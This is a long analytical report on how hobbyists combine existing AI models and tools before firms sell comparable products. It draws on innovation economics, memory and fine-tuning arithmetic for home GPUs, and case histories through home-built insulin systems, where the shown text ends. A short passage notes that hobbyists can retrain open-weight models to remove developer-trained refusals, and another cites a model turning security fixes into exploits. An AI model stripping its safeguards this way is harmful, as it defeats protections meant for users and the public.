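# Hobbyist Integration as an Early Pathway for the Diffusion of AI Capabilities

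## What hobbyist integration is and how it is dated

In hobbyist integration, amateurs working unpaid and in their own time combine existing parts into a system that does something none of the parts does alone. The parts might be a medical sensor and a phone, or an AI model and a few ordinary programs. Amateurs sometimes get such a system running months or years before a firm sells anything like it, so their work may be an early sign of what will later be widely used.

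*Stevens* (Litt, 2025) describes one example, a home assistant of the same name that Geoffrey Litt built for his family from one database table and a few scheduled jobs. It sends them a brief every morning. Its language model is Anthropic's Claude, which Litt pays to use and which returns text only when another program sends it a request. The family chats with Stevens through Telegram, an ordinary messaging app, and a scheduler starts small programs at set times to collect information or send messages. Willison (2025), who wrote about the build a day later, identifies the table as the part the rest of the system is built around. Each row is a "memory" with text, tags and, for items such as calendar entries and weather reports, a date. When an email notice of incoming post arrives, another request to Claude turns it into new rows.

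A language model on its own does not store a record of past conversations or start new ones. The table stores the record, and the scheduler lets the model start conversations. Both are simple tools that existed before 2025.

### Hobbyists, integration and productization

A hobbyist, or amateur, is a person who builds in their own time, without pay, for their own use or interest. This definition draws on Eric von Hippel's *Free Innovation* (2017), which studies innovation by consumers and counts only work done in "unpaid discretionary time". Von Hippel also requires that developers leave the design unprotected so that anyone may copy it. This report does not require this, so someone who builds a family assistant and never shares it outside the home is still a hobbyist.

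Hobbyist integration can involve any level of skill, so its boundary with professional work is hard to draw, and many people who build at weekends write software all week. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 68.3% of the 54,466 people who answered the question about coding outside work did it as a hobby, 19.3% did freelance or contract work and 15% were trying to start a business. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups can overlap. It therefore makes more sense to classify the project than the person. An assistant that a programmer builds for the family is a hobby project, but the same programmer's freelance work is not, and neither is a prototype intended for sale from the start, even if all three look alike for the first few months.

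Nightscout, a system that lets parents of diabetic children read a glucose monitor remotely, is a borderline case of amateur work. According to von Hippel, one of its founders was a software engineer at a supermarket chain and another had designed control systems for oil refineries. They built it unpaid, for their own sons, so it counts as amateur work. But it is evidence of what trained engineers can do in their spare time, and only weak evidence of what a novice could do. Much of the evidence on AI has the same limitation.

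Integration means joining existing parts rather than inventing the most important one. Training a strong language model from scratch takes money and computers that amateurs lack. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. One member said that making a good model was no longer a job for a garage or a small university lab. Members instead combine models that companies have released with tools, data and interfaces from the community, which Lee and colleagues call "assembly". OpenClaw, which spread quickly in early 2026, is also assembly. It is an agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps on its own, and Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes it as free software around an existing model.

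Under the definition used here, integration also has a lower limit: it starts when a person connects a product to something else, so saving a prompt only counts as adjusting the product. Many chat services let a customer save a set of instructions as a "custom agent". *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) treats these agents as one form of application among several, and cites an analysis in which most of them used only what the host service already provided.

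Productization is the step from a working build to something that a firm sells, supports and takes responsibility for. Little of that step need be technical. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about scattered code and difficult installation, and one called it all "a usability nightmare". The person who built a system can tolerate these problems, but a paying customer will not. A firm also has to respond when the product breaks, and it may be liable for the damage. A capability can therefore be easy to build and still take a long time to reach the market.

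### Renting a model or downloading one

An amateur can get access to a model in two ways. The first is to rent it through an application programming interface, or API. The amateur's program sends text over the internet to the provider's computers, along with a key that identifies the account, and the provider returns the model's answer and charges by the amount of text. Stevens works this way. The amateur never has a copy of the model, and the provider can change it, refuse a request or close the account.

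The second way is to download the model. A model consists largely of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter these open-weight models without asking the developer again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

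Lee and colleagues found that forum members had mostly practical reasons for choosing between local models and a provider's API. Some had seen a provider's unannounced update break their work, and others did not want to send private data to a company. Members disagreed about cost. One estimated that processing eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's service. These are members' own calculations, from posts that end in January 2025, and both could well have been right for their own workloads.

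The difference that matters for governing amateurs is who can stop the model. A provider can cut off an API customer immediately, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. Lee and colleagues describe this as the lack of an "undo button", a phrase they take from earlier work on open models.

### Fitting a model into a home computer

Whether an amateur can use downloaded weights depends mainly on memory, and above all on the memory of the graphics card that does the computing. Mistral's *Concept Deep Dive*, a guide from the French AI company, gives the basic sum:

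memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 64 GB of memory, far more than any gaming card has. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which reduces precision. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 16 GB. Mistral reports little or no loss of quality at 8 bits and, for most models, severe loss only below 4 bits.

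The 16 GB covers only the weights. Epoch AI estimates the total memory a card needs by assuming 0.54 bytes per parameter, which it treats as typical of 4-bit models, and adding about 6.6 GiB for the cache (the model's working record of the conversation, here up to 8,000 tokens) and about 2 GiB for other overheads. A GiB is about 7% more than a GB. On these assumptions, the 32-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16.1 + 6.6 + 2 = 24.7 GiB. It does not fit on a card sold as 24 GB, which offers 22.4 GiB, but it fits on a 32 GB card, which offers 29.8 GiB. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models the two cards can hold have about 27 billion and 40 billion parameters. At 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 15 GiB, and the 32-billion model no longer fits on the larger card either unless the owner compresses the cache or accepts slower answers.

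Amateurs can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to give it a style, a subject or a habit. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) points out that adjusting every parameter typically takes data-centre hardware. The usual way to avoid this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. For a table of weights W with d rows and d columns, LoRA trains two smaller tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns), and the model uses W + BA in place of W. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

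*QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) combined the two ideas by keeping the frozen weights in memory at 4 bits and training only the small added tables, which made a 65-billion-parameter model trainable on a single 48 GB card. *ModuLoRA* (2023) reports that training a 30-billion-parameter model takes 19.5 GB of memory with this method and 183.3 GB with LoRA at full precision. More recent measurements agree on the limits of home hardware. In *AQLoRA* (2026), the 16-bit weights of a 14-billion-parameter model took up 27.5 GiB before training began, too much for a 24 GB card, whereas quantized training of the same model peaked at 12 to 15 GiB.

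A hobbyist with one good gaming graphics card can run a mid-sized model and retrain it. Retraining can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in, and the hobbyist needs no one else's permission to do it.

### Five dates and the lead time

To ask whether amateur building predicts anything, one has to put dates on it. Five are useful for any capability:

1. Parts available: the day when the last part that the build needs comes within an amateur's reach, in price as well as in principle.
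2. First working amateur build: the day when some hobbyist's version does its job in ordinary use. A staged demonstration does not count.
3. First small-scale seller: the day when someone, often one of the builders, starts to sell copies, kits or installation.
4. First product from an established firm: the day when a company with an existing business releases something comparable and supports it.
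5. Mass use: the day when use passes some stated threshold, for instance a share of households.

The lead time is the fourth date minus the second. If a hobbyist had a device working in March 2024 and a large firm released its own in September 2025, the lead time would be eighteen months. It is negative if the firm came first.

All five dates are hard to pin down. Official statistics help little with the early ones, because national statisticians follow OECD definitions, which treat a new product as implemented only when it is introduced on the market. Von Hippel objects that this rule leaves out designs people give away. Researchers therefore have to look for the second date in forum posts, photographs and recollections, which give only a latest possible date. The Nightscout story that von Hippel retells, for example, includes a dated tweet with a picture of a working cable and phone, but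 the setup must have worked before its maker photographed it. Similarly, Litt's post shows that a family assistant of this kind existed by April 2025 but does not show who made the first one. Dating the early steps too late makes lead times look shorter than they were.

The choice of cases creates a bias in the opposite direction, which I suspect matters more. Many amateur builds never become products, so they have no fourth date and no lead time. A history that starts from successful products and works back to the amateurs behind them omits these failures and makes amateur building look like a better predictor than it is. For a build that no firm has yet copied, the time since it first worked is only a minimum lead time.

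With AI, the first date is moving quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted about 4,900 ready-made tools for connecting models to other software in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. The share of new servers (the programs that offer these tools) with signs of AI co-authorship rose from 6% to 62%. With parts appearing at this rate, a project that hobbyists cannot build now can become a weekend's work within months.

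### Timing and control

Hobbyist integration raises two questions. The first is how often capabilities that hobbyists have working come into wide use, and how soon. The second is what can govern amateur building, since most product rules apply to sellers and hobbyists sell nothing. The candidates include laws that cover private conduct and the terms set by intermediaries, the firms that amateurs depend on, such as model providers, hosting sites and payment companies.

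Both questions matter for misuse, since the skills that produce a family assistant can also produce a tool for fraud or harassment. A long lead time gives regulators warning, but during that time a harmful capability circulates with no firm responsible for it. A rule that takes effect when the first commercial product appears will be late by the full lead time. People who build tools to cause harm also have good reason not to post photographs of their work, so the second date may become known only when there are victims.

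How much others can do to limit a builder's use of a model depends on whether the builder has downloaded its weights or uses it through an API. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. If the model had been available only through an API, its provider could have started refusing such requests, but copies already downloaded keep working as before.

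## Theories of why users build before firms sell

An eighteen-month lead could be luck, so amateur builds help with prediction only if something regularly leads users to act before firms do. One possible explanation, which innovation researchers have offered since the 1980s, is that a person who needs something can justify making it just for themselves, while a firm has to believe there is a market for it.

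### Lead users

The idea came out of market research. In *Lead Users*, Eric von Hippel (1986) pointed out that firms ask customers what they need, but most customers lack the experience to answer when a product is very new or its field is changing fast. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) added a reason from studies of problem solving, which showed that the more recently people have used an object in its familiar way, the harder they find it to use it in a new way. Typical users of existing products are therefore poorly placed to judge unfamiliar ones.

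In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), von Hippel focuses on lead users, the few who already live with a problem. They are ahead on an important market trend, so they have needs now that many others will have later, and they expect to gain a lot from a solution. The expected gain explains why they build, and their position on the trend explains why strangers later want what they built. The founders of Nightscout had both traits. A child's blood sugar can fall dangerously overnight, which gave them a strong reason to build, and many more families now use the kind of glucose monitor they were adapting.

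The theory's main weakness is that it gives no way to tell real trends from false ones. When someone builds a strange device, it is hard to tell at the time whether they are ahead of the market or just have unusual tastes. Studies in several fields have found that users with the two traits innovate more, but an observer must already have a trend in mind before using the theory to identify which users to watch.

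Firms may lag behind users even when they know about a need. Morrison, Roberts and von Hippel asked development managers at two suppliers of library catalogue systems to assess changes that Australian libraries had made to their own copies. The managers rated 25 of the 39 changes as having at least medium commercial importance, but thought that only 10–20% of them gave their firms new information. Two managers' opinions are weak evidence, but they fit von Hippel's explanation that a firm can know about an emerging need for years before it expects to profit from meeting it.

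### Building or buying

A user with an unmet need could also pay a specialist to make the product, but von Hippel gives several reasons why this is often a bad deal for both sides. The customer wants an exact fit, while the maker wants to use its existing materials and methods and to end up with something it can sell again. People also judge a product they buy more strictly than one they make themselves, and the maker has to allow for that in its price. An engineer might happily use a Lego controller in a machine they build for their own factory, but see the same part in an expensive purchased machine as a sign of poor quality.

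The law widens the gap between when users build and when firms sell. A seller in the United States gives an implied warranty that a product is fit for its intended use, and may be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn buyers. People who build for themselves generally face no legal risk if a failure hurts only them.

Sarah Slaughter studied stressed-skin panels, the foam-filled boards that form the outer shell of some houses, and found that builders had developed 82% of 34 improvements in how the panels are installed. They usually did so on site, in response to a problem that had just stopped work. The average fix took half a day and cost $153, while waiting for a manufacturer to deliver the same solution would have cost an average of $12,367 in delays alone. Manufacturers also had to prove that a new panel met each locality's building code, which could take years, while a builder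 only had to convince the local inspector. Because these builders were paid tradespeople, the study supports the economic argument for building one's own solution but provides little evidence about hobbyists' abilities.

Von Hippel and Carliss Baldwin of Harvard Business School reduced the choice to a small model. Solving a problem costs the same amount, S, whoever does it. A manufacturer also pays a fixed cost T to set up sales, plus a cost t for dealing with each customer, and it cannot charge more than S, because above that price the customer would build instead. With N customers it makes money only if:

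N × (S − t) > S + T

In von Hippel's model, a person whose problem is unique will always build. In his illustration, a manufacturer's fixed transaction cost is ten times the cost of solving the problem, and its transaction cost per customer is a quarter of the cost of solving it, so it needs at least 15 customers. If between 2 and 14 people have the problem, no firm serves them, and each of them solves it separately unless they share designs.

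Some people also enjoy the work. Von Hippel compares them to crossword solvers, who want to solve the puzzle themselves. Because part of the effort of building is itself a benefit to them, they will take on projects that don't seem worthwhile for the finished product alone.

### From a new design space to an established firm

The choice between building and buying explains a single build. Baldwin, Christoph Hienerth and von Hippel arranged such choices into a sequence in *How User Innovations Become Commercial Products* (2006).

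User innovation begins when someone sees a new "design space", a range of possible activities and equipment for them, most of which nobody has tried. Users explore the space by building for themselves, and each continues as long as the next attempt seems worth the time and money. They soon find one another and form a community because they benefit from sharing designs. If ten people each make one design and show it to the rest, everyone can choose the best of ten after making only one, and since none of them is selling anything, they lose little by sharing.

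Then other people want the equipment without having to make it, and some of the innovators begin to make copies for them. These user-manufacturers typically work by hand, with little capital and high costs per item. Working this way suits a period in which designs keep changing, because the makers have no expensive tooling that a new design would make worthless. Established firms enter last, when most of the good ideas have been found and designs have settled enough to justify large investments that make each copy cheap.

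Settled designs matter because a firm has to sell enough copies of one design to recover the cost of its tooling. Suppose that making an item by hand costs $300 and needs almost no equipment, while a $200,000 mould cuts the cost of each item to $60. The mould saves $240 an item, so it pays for itself after about 830 copies of one design. If a better design replaces the old one every season and each sells 100 copies, no sensible firm would buy the mould, however popular the activity is.

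In *Free Innovation*, von Hippel argues that users tend to create new functions, while firms tend to improve convenience and reliability, which every customer values a little. Among important innovations in two kinds of scientific instrument, users made 82% of the 17 that added a new function, and firms made 87% of the 24 that improved convenience or reliability. The first commercial product may therefore look like a more convenient or reliable version of something users already had.

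The three researchers checked the sequence against the history of a single sport, rodeo kayaking. The last step also depends on the design space running out of good ideas, and von Hippel accepts that this poorly describes fields with no agreed limits, such as the functions people want in a smartphone. AI agents look like another such field. Software also needs no moulds, so firms have less reason to wait for designs to settle. The cost of testing, security, support and liability is more likely to delay established software firms.

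### When a design is worth making

Baldwin and von Hippel (2011), in *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, asked a broader question: which designs can a lone user, an open community or a selling firm (a "producer") afford to make at all? Each compares the value it expects, V, with four costs:

V > d + c + u + t

Here d is the cost of creating the design, c the cost of communicating about it with people outside one's organisation, u the cost of producing the thing from the design, and t the cost of transactions, including protecting the design, writing contracts and collecting payment. To simplify, Baldwin and von Hippel subtract production and transaction costs from the value and work with the remainder, v.

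Building is worthwhile for a lone user when the value of the design to them (v) exceeds the cost of designing it (d), whatever the size of the market. The user doesn't have to explain the need to anyone else, because they are also the designer, which is why people could build for themselves long before the telephone.

A producer needs its revenue, after production and transaction costs, to cover both design and communication:

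price × number of buyers > d + c

A firm can afford designs far beyond any one user's means, provided that there are enough buyers and it can reach them cheaply. The price it can charge is limited because people who could build the product for less have no reason to buy it.

A member of an open community makes the parts that are worth more to them than they cost, and shares them if the expected value of what others contribute exceeds the cost of taking part. In a hypothetical example, the other parts of a system are worth $2,000 in total to one member, and four other members are each 50% likely to supply a quarter of them. The member can expect $1,000 of work in return, and will join if talking, documenting and coordinating cost less than that. If five members each spend $2,000 on their own part, together they produce a design that cost $10,000, which none of them could have justified spending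 alone. This works only if the design divides into parts that people can make separately.

In another invented example, a user would gain $3,000 from a working system and can build it with $2,000 of effort. The user gains $1,000 overall and so builds it, even if nobody else wants one. A firm considering the same capability has $500,000 of fixed costs, including design, testing and marketing, and makes $50 on each sale, so it needs 10,000 buyers to break even. If 2,000 people want the system, the firm stays out, and only people who build the system have it. If that number grows by half every year, it passes 10,000 after about four years, which is roughly the users' lead over the firm.

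The calculation implies that the lead time is the time demand takes to grow from one keen person to a market that covers a firm's costs, plus the time the firm needs to notice and act. If demand never grows that far, no firm enters the market, and the amateur build was not an early sign of a commercial product.

### When coding tools cut the cost of design

*Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly found user-made tools among people with unusual technical resources or access to professional help, because implementation skills remained scarce. AI coding tools reduce that scarcity, which means a lower design cost, d, in Baldwin and von Hippel's 2011 model. They had already predicted that cheaper computing would open one class of designs after another to individual users and communities.

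Suppose that coding tools cut design work by 90%. The cost of the user's effort falls tenfold, from $2,000 to $200, so people who would gain only $250 now find the system worth building. The firm benefits less because the tools reduce only its design costs. If it spent $300,000 of its $500,000 in fixed costs on design and the rest on testing, marketing, support and legal work, its fixed costs fall to $230,000 and it needs 4,600 buyers, about half the original 10,000.

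Cheap design also lowers the price the firm can charge its keenest users. Before the change, it could have charged them up to $2,000 each, the cost of building their own, and covered its costs with 250 buyers. Now they can build their own for $200, so the firm can charge them no more than that and would need at least 1,150 buyers. A small market of skilled people is harder to serve profitably, even though the product is cheaper to develop. As a result, some capabilities may come into wide use without an established product, and a forecaster who waits for one would miss them.

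Communities may also weaken. The member in the earlier example shared because the other parts were worth $500 each but would have cost $2,000 each to make. If they cost $200 each, making them alone is worthwhile, and joining brings less benefit for the same coordination effort. More people would then build similar things privately, and fewer of these builds would leave a public record that could be used to date them.

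The shift may not go as far as the arithmetic implies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that a subscription buys more than code, including updates, support and a product that already works with other systems. It treats open-source software as a partial precedent, because free code has long been available but somebody still has to choose, adapt, check and maintain it. A hobbyist who leaves this work out of the estimate will find that the $200 tool costs more than expected in its second year.

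Evidence on what people do when design gets cheaper is limited. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI led programmers to try more libraries (packages of ready-made code) that were new to them and to combine libraries in new ways, which is close to integration as defined here. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) expects the main question to shift from whether a program is technically feasible to what other purposes justify writing one, but leaves open whether total demand for software will grow disproportionately.

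*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) builds on von Hippel's idea of "sticky" information, which is hard to transfer from where it arose. Users know their own needs, and firms know how to make things. The paper suggests that if AI gives users the firms' half of that knowledge, firms can become "publishers" that pick out the designs with a mass market and distribute them. The lead time would then shrink, since the firm would skip most of the design work and start from a version that people already used.

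### Why free designs spread less than they could

On von Hippel's account, free designs spread less than they should, which would give publishers a role in spreading them. A firm that sells a product earns more from each extra buyer, so it pays for advertising, instructions and a working installer. Amateurs who give a design away must use their own time and money to help others adopt it, and they receive none of what the adopters save.

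In *Free Innovation*, von Hippel treats innovators' weak incentive to help others adopt their work as a market failure. Society would do best if spending on diffusion continued until another dollar saved adopters together only a dollar. Suppose that four hours of writing clear instructions would save 1,000 strangers half an hour each. The instructions would save 500 hours in total, but the writer would get none of that time back and may well not write them.

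Other people can lose the benefit of a builder's work at three points. Builders may design only for their own needs, when a small change would make the design useful to many others. They may stop improving it once it is good enough for them, even if it still has bugs. Or they may finish something useful and tell hardly anyone. The complaints about installation on r/LocalLLaMA fit this theory.

A badly documented free design shuts out people who lack the skill to use it, so an amateur capability can remain within a technically able group for years even at a price of zero. A firm with exclusive rights instead shuts out people with too little money, because it charges more than a copy costs to make.

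Some motives counteract the shortfall. Builders may enjoy helping others, or want a reputation that grows with the number of users. Collaborators on a project have to write things down for one another, and outsiders can read the same notes. Surveys of how far user designs spread find that most do not, though this is only partly a failure, since many would be of no use to anyone else. AI tools could reduce the shortfall by giving adopters an agent that can read poor instructions and repair a broken installation, work the author had no reason to do. If so, rough designs, including harmful ones, would spread further than they used to.

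### Slow organisations and violent users

Von Hippel's theories explain who builds and who sells, but are less concerned with how quickly institutions change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, addresses that question. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades, and they compare AI mainly with electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after they had redesigned whole factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Adoption is slower still in areas where mistakes can kill or ruin someone, because organisations and regulators want evidence first.

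Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI diffuses slowly because firms must change procedures, responsibilities and skills, and better models do not automatically speed up those changes. Their argument does not depend on equipment, so it applies even though AI arrives over connections that offices already have, while factories had to replace buildings and machinery. *Who is using AI to code?* leans towards optimism about productivity but also accepts that the early effects of general-purpose technologies are hard to find while firms reorganise around them.

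Almost none of these obstacles apply to a hobbyist. A family that wants an assistant has no purchasing department, no auditors and no staff to retrain. The two accounts are compatible, and together they imply that amateurs can adopt a capability long before institutions do. An amateur build is therefore much stronger evidence of what individuals will soon be able to do than of when a hospital or bank will do it, so forecasts of mass use need to specify whether they mean individuals or institutions.

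Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, studies violent groups, which the innovation literature mostly leaves out. Her *Power to the People* (2020) contrasts periods in which governments kept the most powerful technologies closed, as with nuclear weapons, with open periods in which private people could buy, copy and adapt them. Its main historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. She argues that violent groups tend to take up technologies that are cheap, accessible, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and useful for many purposes. These technologies are often available off the shelf and work well with other new ones. They are usually not cutting-edge, and spread to such groups in a second or third wave of innovation.

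On this view, violent groups are seldom lead users because, despite their strong need, they prefer tools that other people have already made dependable. Her main cases did not begin with amateurs either. Alfred Nobel sold dynamite for blasting, and the Soviet army commissioned the rifle. The date when someone makes a harmful capability usable by unskilled people may therefore matter more than the date when an expert first gets it working. However, her cases are weapons, and a group that stakes its members' lives on a device has good reason to want a mature one. A fraudster or harasser loses little time if an unreliable program fails, and may well adopt one sooner.

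### Where firms should come first

Users have no advantage over firms when a design costs more than it is worth to any one user and cannot be divided into parts. Baldwin and von Hippel give the example of the central processing chip, which Intel develops and which amateurs and other firms then build around. Large language models are similar in that a firm develops the model first, though an amateur may still be the first to build a particular system from it. Firms also have the advantage in physical goods that a factory must design together with its production line. Dividing up the work can weaken firms' advantage, even in medicine. For example, people with the nerve disease ALS ran their own trial of lithium through a website that the firm PatientsLikeMe provided.

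Secrecy favours firms in two ways. A producer that expects to keep a design exclusive can hope for profits large enough to justify starting early. Amateurs also cannot easily combine parts that they have no means of connecting to. The Nightscout builders, for example, had to work around a monitor that did not send its data to the internet. But Baldwin and von Hippel note that people and firms share less when they compete with one another, so in a competitive field such as financial trading, a firm may appear to be first only because earlier builders kept their work secret.

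Legal liability can extend or reduce an amateur's lead over firms. When a failure would hurt only the builder, liability holds back sellers and extends that lead, as it did with the house panels. When a failure could injure other people, or the law requires approval before anyone may use a product, the builder faces the burden too. Baldwin and von Hippel count regulation as a cost for lone users, communities and producers alike, and name drugs, aircraft and cars as heavily regulated products. Firms can bear the same cost more easily because they can spread it over many buyers. If approval costs $100,000, a firm with 10,000 buyers recovers it at $10 each, while an amateur with one user has to pay it all.

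## Histories of products that users built first

Researchers can check whether users made a product before firms did by tracing it from what people now buy back to its first maker. They have done this for kayaks and banking services, and the people who built insulin systems at home dated much of their own work at the time. Users came first in most of these cases, and firms took between two years and about two decades to follow.

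### Kayaks

The sequence from users to user-manufacturers to established firms comes from rodeo kayaking, in which paddlers do flips and other tricks in rough water. *How user innovations become commercial products* (Baldwin, Hienerth and von Hippel, 2006) dates the first rodeo moves to 1968–70. Some paddlers were making boats for others by the early 1970s. Two larger firms, Uniroyal and Hollowform, entered in the mid-1970s, roughly four to eight years after the first moves. A second cycle of user designs began in the 1980s. The paper counts 8 major and 46 minor equipment innovations in all.

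Hienerth, von Hippel and Jensen (2011), in *User community vs. producer innovation development efficiency*, studied innovation across whitewater kayaking from 1955 onward. They searched the magazines of the American Whitewater Affiliation for equipment that writers had called interesting, important or significant, and found 128 candidates. They dropped those that improved only appearance, then asked four experts to add and remove items: a historian of the sport, a documentary filmmaker and two champion kayakers who had founded kayak firms. Users developed 94 of the 108 innovations on the final list.

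| Period | Important innovations by users | Important innovations by producers | Users' direct spending per innovation | Producers' direct spending per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–73 | 50 | 0 | $1.8 million | none made ($10.1 million spent) |
| 1974–2000 | 30 | 10 | $6.5 million | $6.1 million |
| 1980–90 (squirt boats) | 14 | 0 | $1.4 million | none made ($1.9 million spent) |
| 2000–10 | 0 | 4 | none made ($60 million spent) | $3.1 million |
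| All periods | 94 | 14 | $3.9 million | $6.1 million |

Early whitewater kayakers built their own boats from fibreglass, which is cheap and easy to work with at home. By 1956 magazines were describing shorter hulls and hulls with raised ends that turned more easily. Some builders made copies for friends at their clubs, and small local companies grew out of this work. But fibreglass broke too easily on rocks, and in 1973 Hollowform began to mould users' designs in polyethylene. Sales of whitewater kayaks rose about a hundredfold by 2000.

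Counting from 1956, the lead time is at least 17 years rather than four to eight. Both figures are defensible, because one is measured from the start of the whitewater kayak and the other from the start of a way of using it. Anyone who quotes a lead time for an AI capability will face the same choice, since "an agent that reads email" and "an agent that runs a household" first appeared at different times.

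Firms may stay away from a design they know about because they can't yet mass-produce it, as happened in the second cycle. From 1980, a small group of kayakers developed squirt boats, which had so little buoyancy that a paddler could push them right under the water. Each boat therefore had to match its owner's weight, which ruled out mass production, and two small manufacturers together sold about 1,000 hand-made copies a year. Firms waited about twenty years for a solution to this design problem. Around 2000, makers arrived at hulls that kept most of the buoyancy in the middle, so that one moulded plastic boat could do many of the same tricks for paddlers of different weights.

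Hienerth and colleagues emphasise that users were about three times as efficient as producers. To estimate users' costs, they surveyed 201 kayakers who had made equipment, asked how much time and money they had spent each year, and multiplied the answers by the estimated number of innovating kayakers. They valued the time at the US minimum wage. On these direct costs alone, users spent 64% as much as producers on each important innovation. The researchers then added 25% to producers' costs for overheads such as rent and management, and took 35% off users' costs because respondents attributed about that share of their motivation to enjoyment, learning and helping others. These adjustments brought the costs to $2.4 million for users and $7.6 million for producers.

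The threefold gap therefore depends a lot on the adjustments, and also on timing. Users made 50 of their 94 innovations before 1974, when producers made nothing the experts thought important and the easy ideas were still available, as Hienerth and colleagues acknowledge. From 1974 on, users spent about $275 million on 44 innovations, or $6.2 million each, while producers spent about $74 million on 14, or $5.3 million each. The minimum wage probably also undervalues early kayakers' time, since many were engineers. The study is good evidence that users explore a new field first, but much weaker evidence that they still innovate at lower cost once firms are trying too.

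Its division of makers into users and producers is also less clear-cut than the totals suggest. A kayaker who sold a few handmade boats still counted as a user, because only incorporated firms counted as producers, but a user whom a firm had paid for help counted as a producer. Skilled kayakers founded most of the firms. The flat planing hull, which lets a kayak skim across a wave, is classed as a 1995 producer innovation because its designer, the champion kayaker Corran Addison, was working for kayak companies. The 2006 history did not credit it to a producer. The plastic hull is also classed as a producer innovation, although Hollowform made plastic trash cans and took up kayaks only after Tom Johnson, a Los Angeles fireman and amateur paddler, and a friend on its staff persuaded the executives.

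### Banking services

Oliveira and von Hippel (2009), in *Users as Service Innovators*, applied the same approach to services. They listed 47 services, such as overdraft protection, home equity credit lines and mobile banking, that US banks had introduced between 1975 and 2008 and that the five largest US banks offered in 2009. For each one, they asked whether any customer, either a person or a company, had been doing the same job without a bank's help before a bank offered the service. Customers had done so in 40 cases (85%), banks came first in four, and customers and banks shared the credit in three.

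Sweep accounts, which move idle money from a current account into one that pays interest, are a typical example. Banks offered them to companies in the 1980s and to individuals in 1994. Long before that, customers were watching their balances and moving the money themselves. The bank's version was more convenient, but customers could no longer adjust a transfer to account for something only they knew, such as a bill due next week.

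To find out whether users or banks developed a service first, Oliveira and von Hippel read books on personal and corporate finance from the 1960s to the 1980s. If a book advised readers to do something by hand before any bank offered to do it for them, the researchers counted the service as user-developed. Sometimes they relied on logic instead, reasoning that people must have paid their bills by cash or cheque before banks offered automatic payment. They also consulted a panel of 12 banking experts.

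This test is very easy to pass because most conveniences that a bank sells replace a chore somebody was already doing. Writing a cheque for the gas bill every month is hardly a prototype of automatic payment in the way that a fibreglass hull is a prototype of a plastic one.

The published version, *Users as service innovators* (Oliveira and von Hippel, 2011), separates computerized services from their manual versions. Non-bank firms were the first to develop and use 55% of the computerized commercial services, and individual customers were the first with 44% of the computerized retail services. Users had almost always carried out the manual versions first. The drop from 85% therefore comes mainly from counting only a working computer system as the first version, instead of any way of getting the job done.

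The 44% figure is the most relevant of these to hobbyist integration because it concerns individuals and working systems. The 55% describes companies whose staff built tools in paid time. An earlier survey that Oliveira and von Hippel cite comes closer to hobbyists. About 1,300 research engineers at a telecoms firm were asked by email whether they had found new ways to bank from home, and 15 described one. That is about 1% of a technically able group, although some who had built something may not have replied.

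The 2009 paper gives no lead times and states only that users were ahead by a long way, but one can set a minimum for one service, the bank statement that totals a customer's accounts. A 1963 financial guide told readers to add up what they held in all their accounts. The paper's sample contains only services that banks introduced from 1975 onwards, so the bank version came at least 12 years later. But people were adding up their money with a pen long before 1963. A lead measured from when they began could run to centuries, and it would not help predict when the product would appear.

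Fifteen of the services exist in both a corporate and a retail version, and in every case banks offered the corporate one first. Oliveira and von Hippel do not know why, but suggest that companies may push harder for a service or be more profitable to serve. Because individuals got the commercial version later than companies did, performing the service themselves was their only option for longer.

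### Home-built insulin systems

Oliveira and von Hippel removed one service from their sample because banks could not legally offer it until 2004. That is reasonable for comparing users with banks, but it leaves out the kind of case, like that of the artificial pancreas, in which users could have the longest lead over companies.

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, and too much or too little is dangerous. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, which measures their sugar level every few minutes, and a pump, which delivers the insulin. Traditionally the wearer read the monitor and adjusted the pump. An artificial pancreas, or closed-loop system, adds a program that does this automatically. Most are "hybrid" systems, which still need the wearer to enter their meals.

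Firms already sold pumps that received readings from a glucose monitor, and some of these paused insulin automatically when sugar was low, but no commercial system yet gave extra insulin when it was high. According to proto.life's *Medicine ignored this insulin problem hackers solved it* (2018), the missing piece came when a hacker, Ben West, discovered that certain older Medtronic pumps would accept outside commands. In December 2014, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand used one of these pumps and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to build a system that adjusted Lewis's insulin automatically based on her glucose readings. This is integration in the sense used here because every part except their software already existed.

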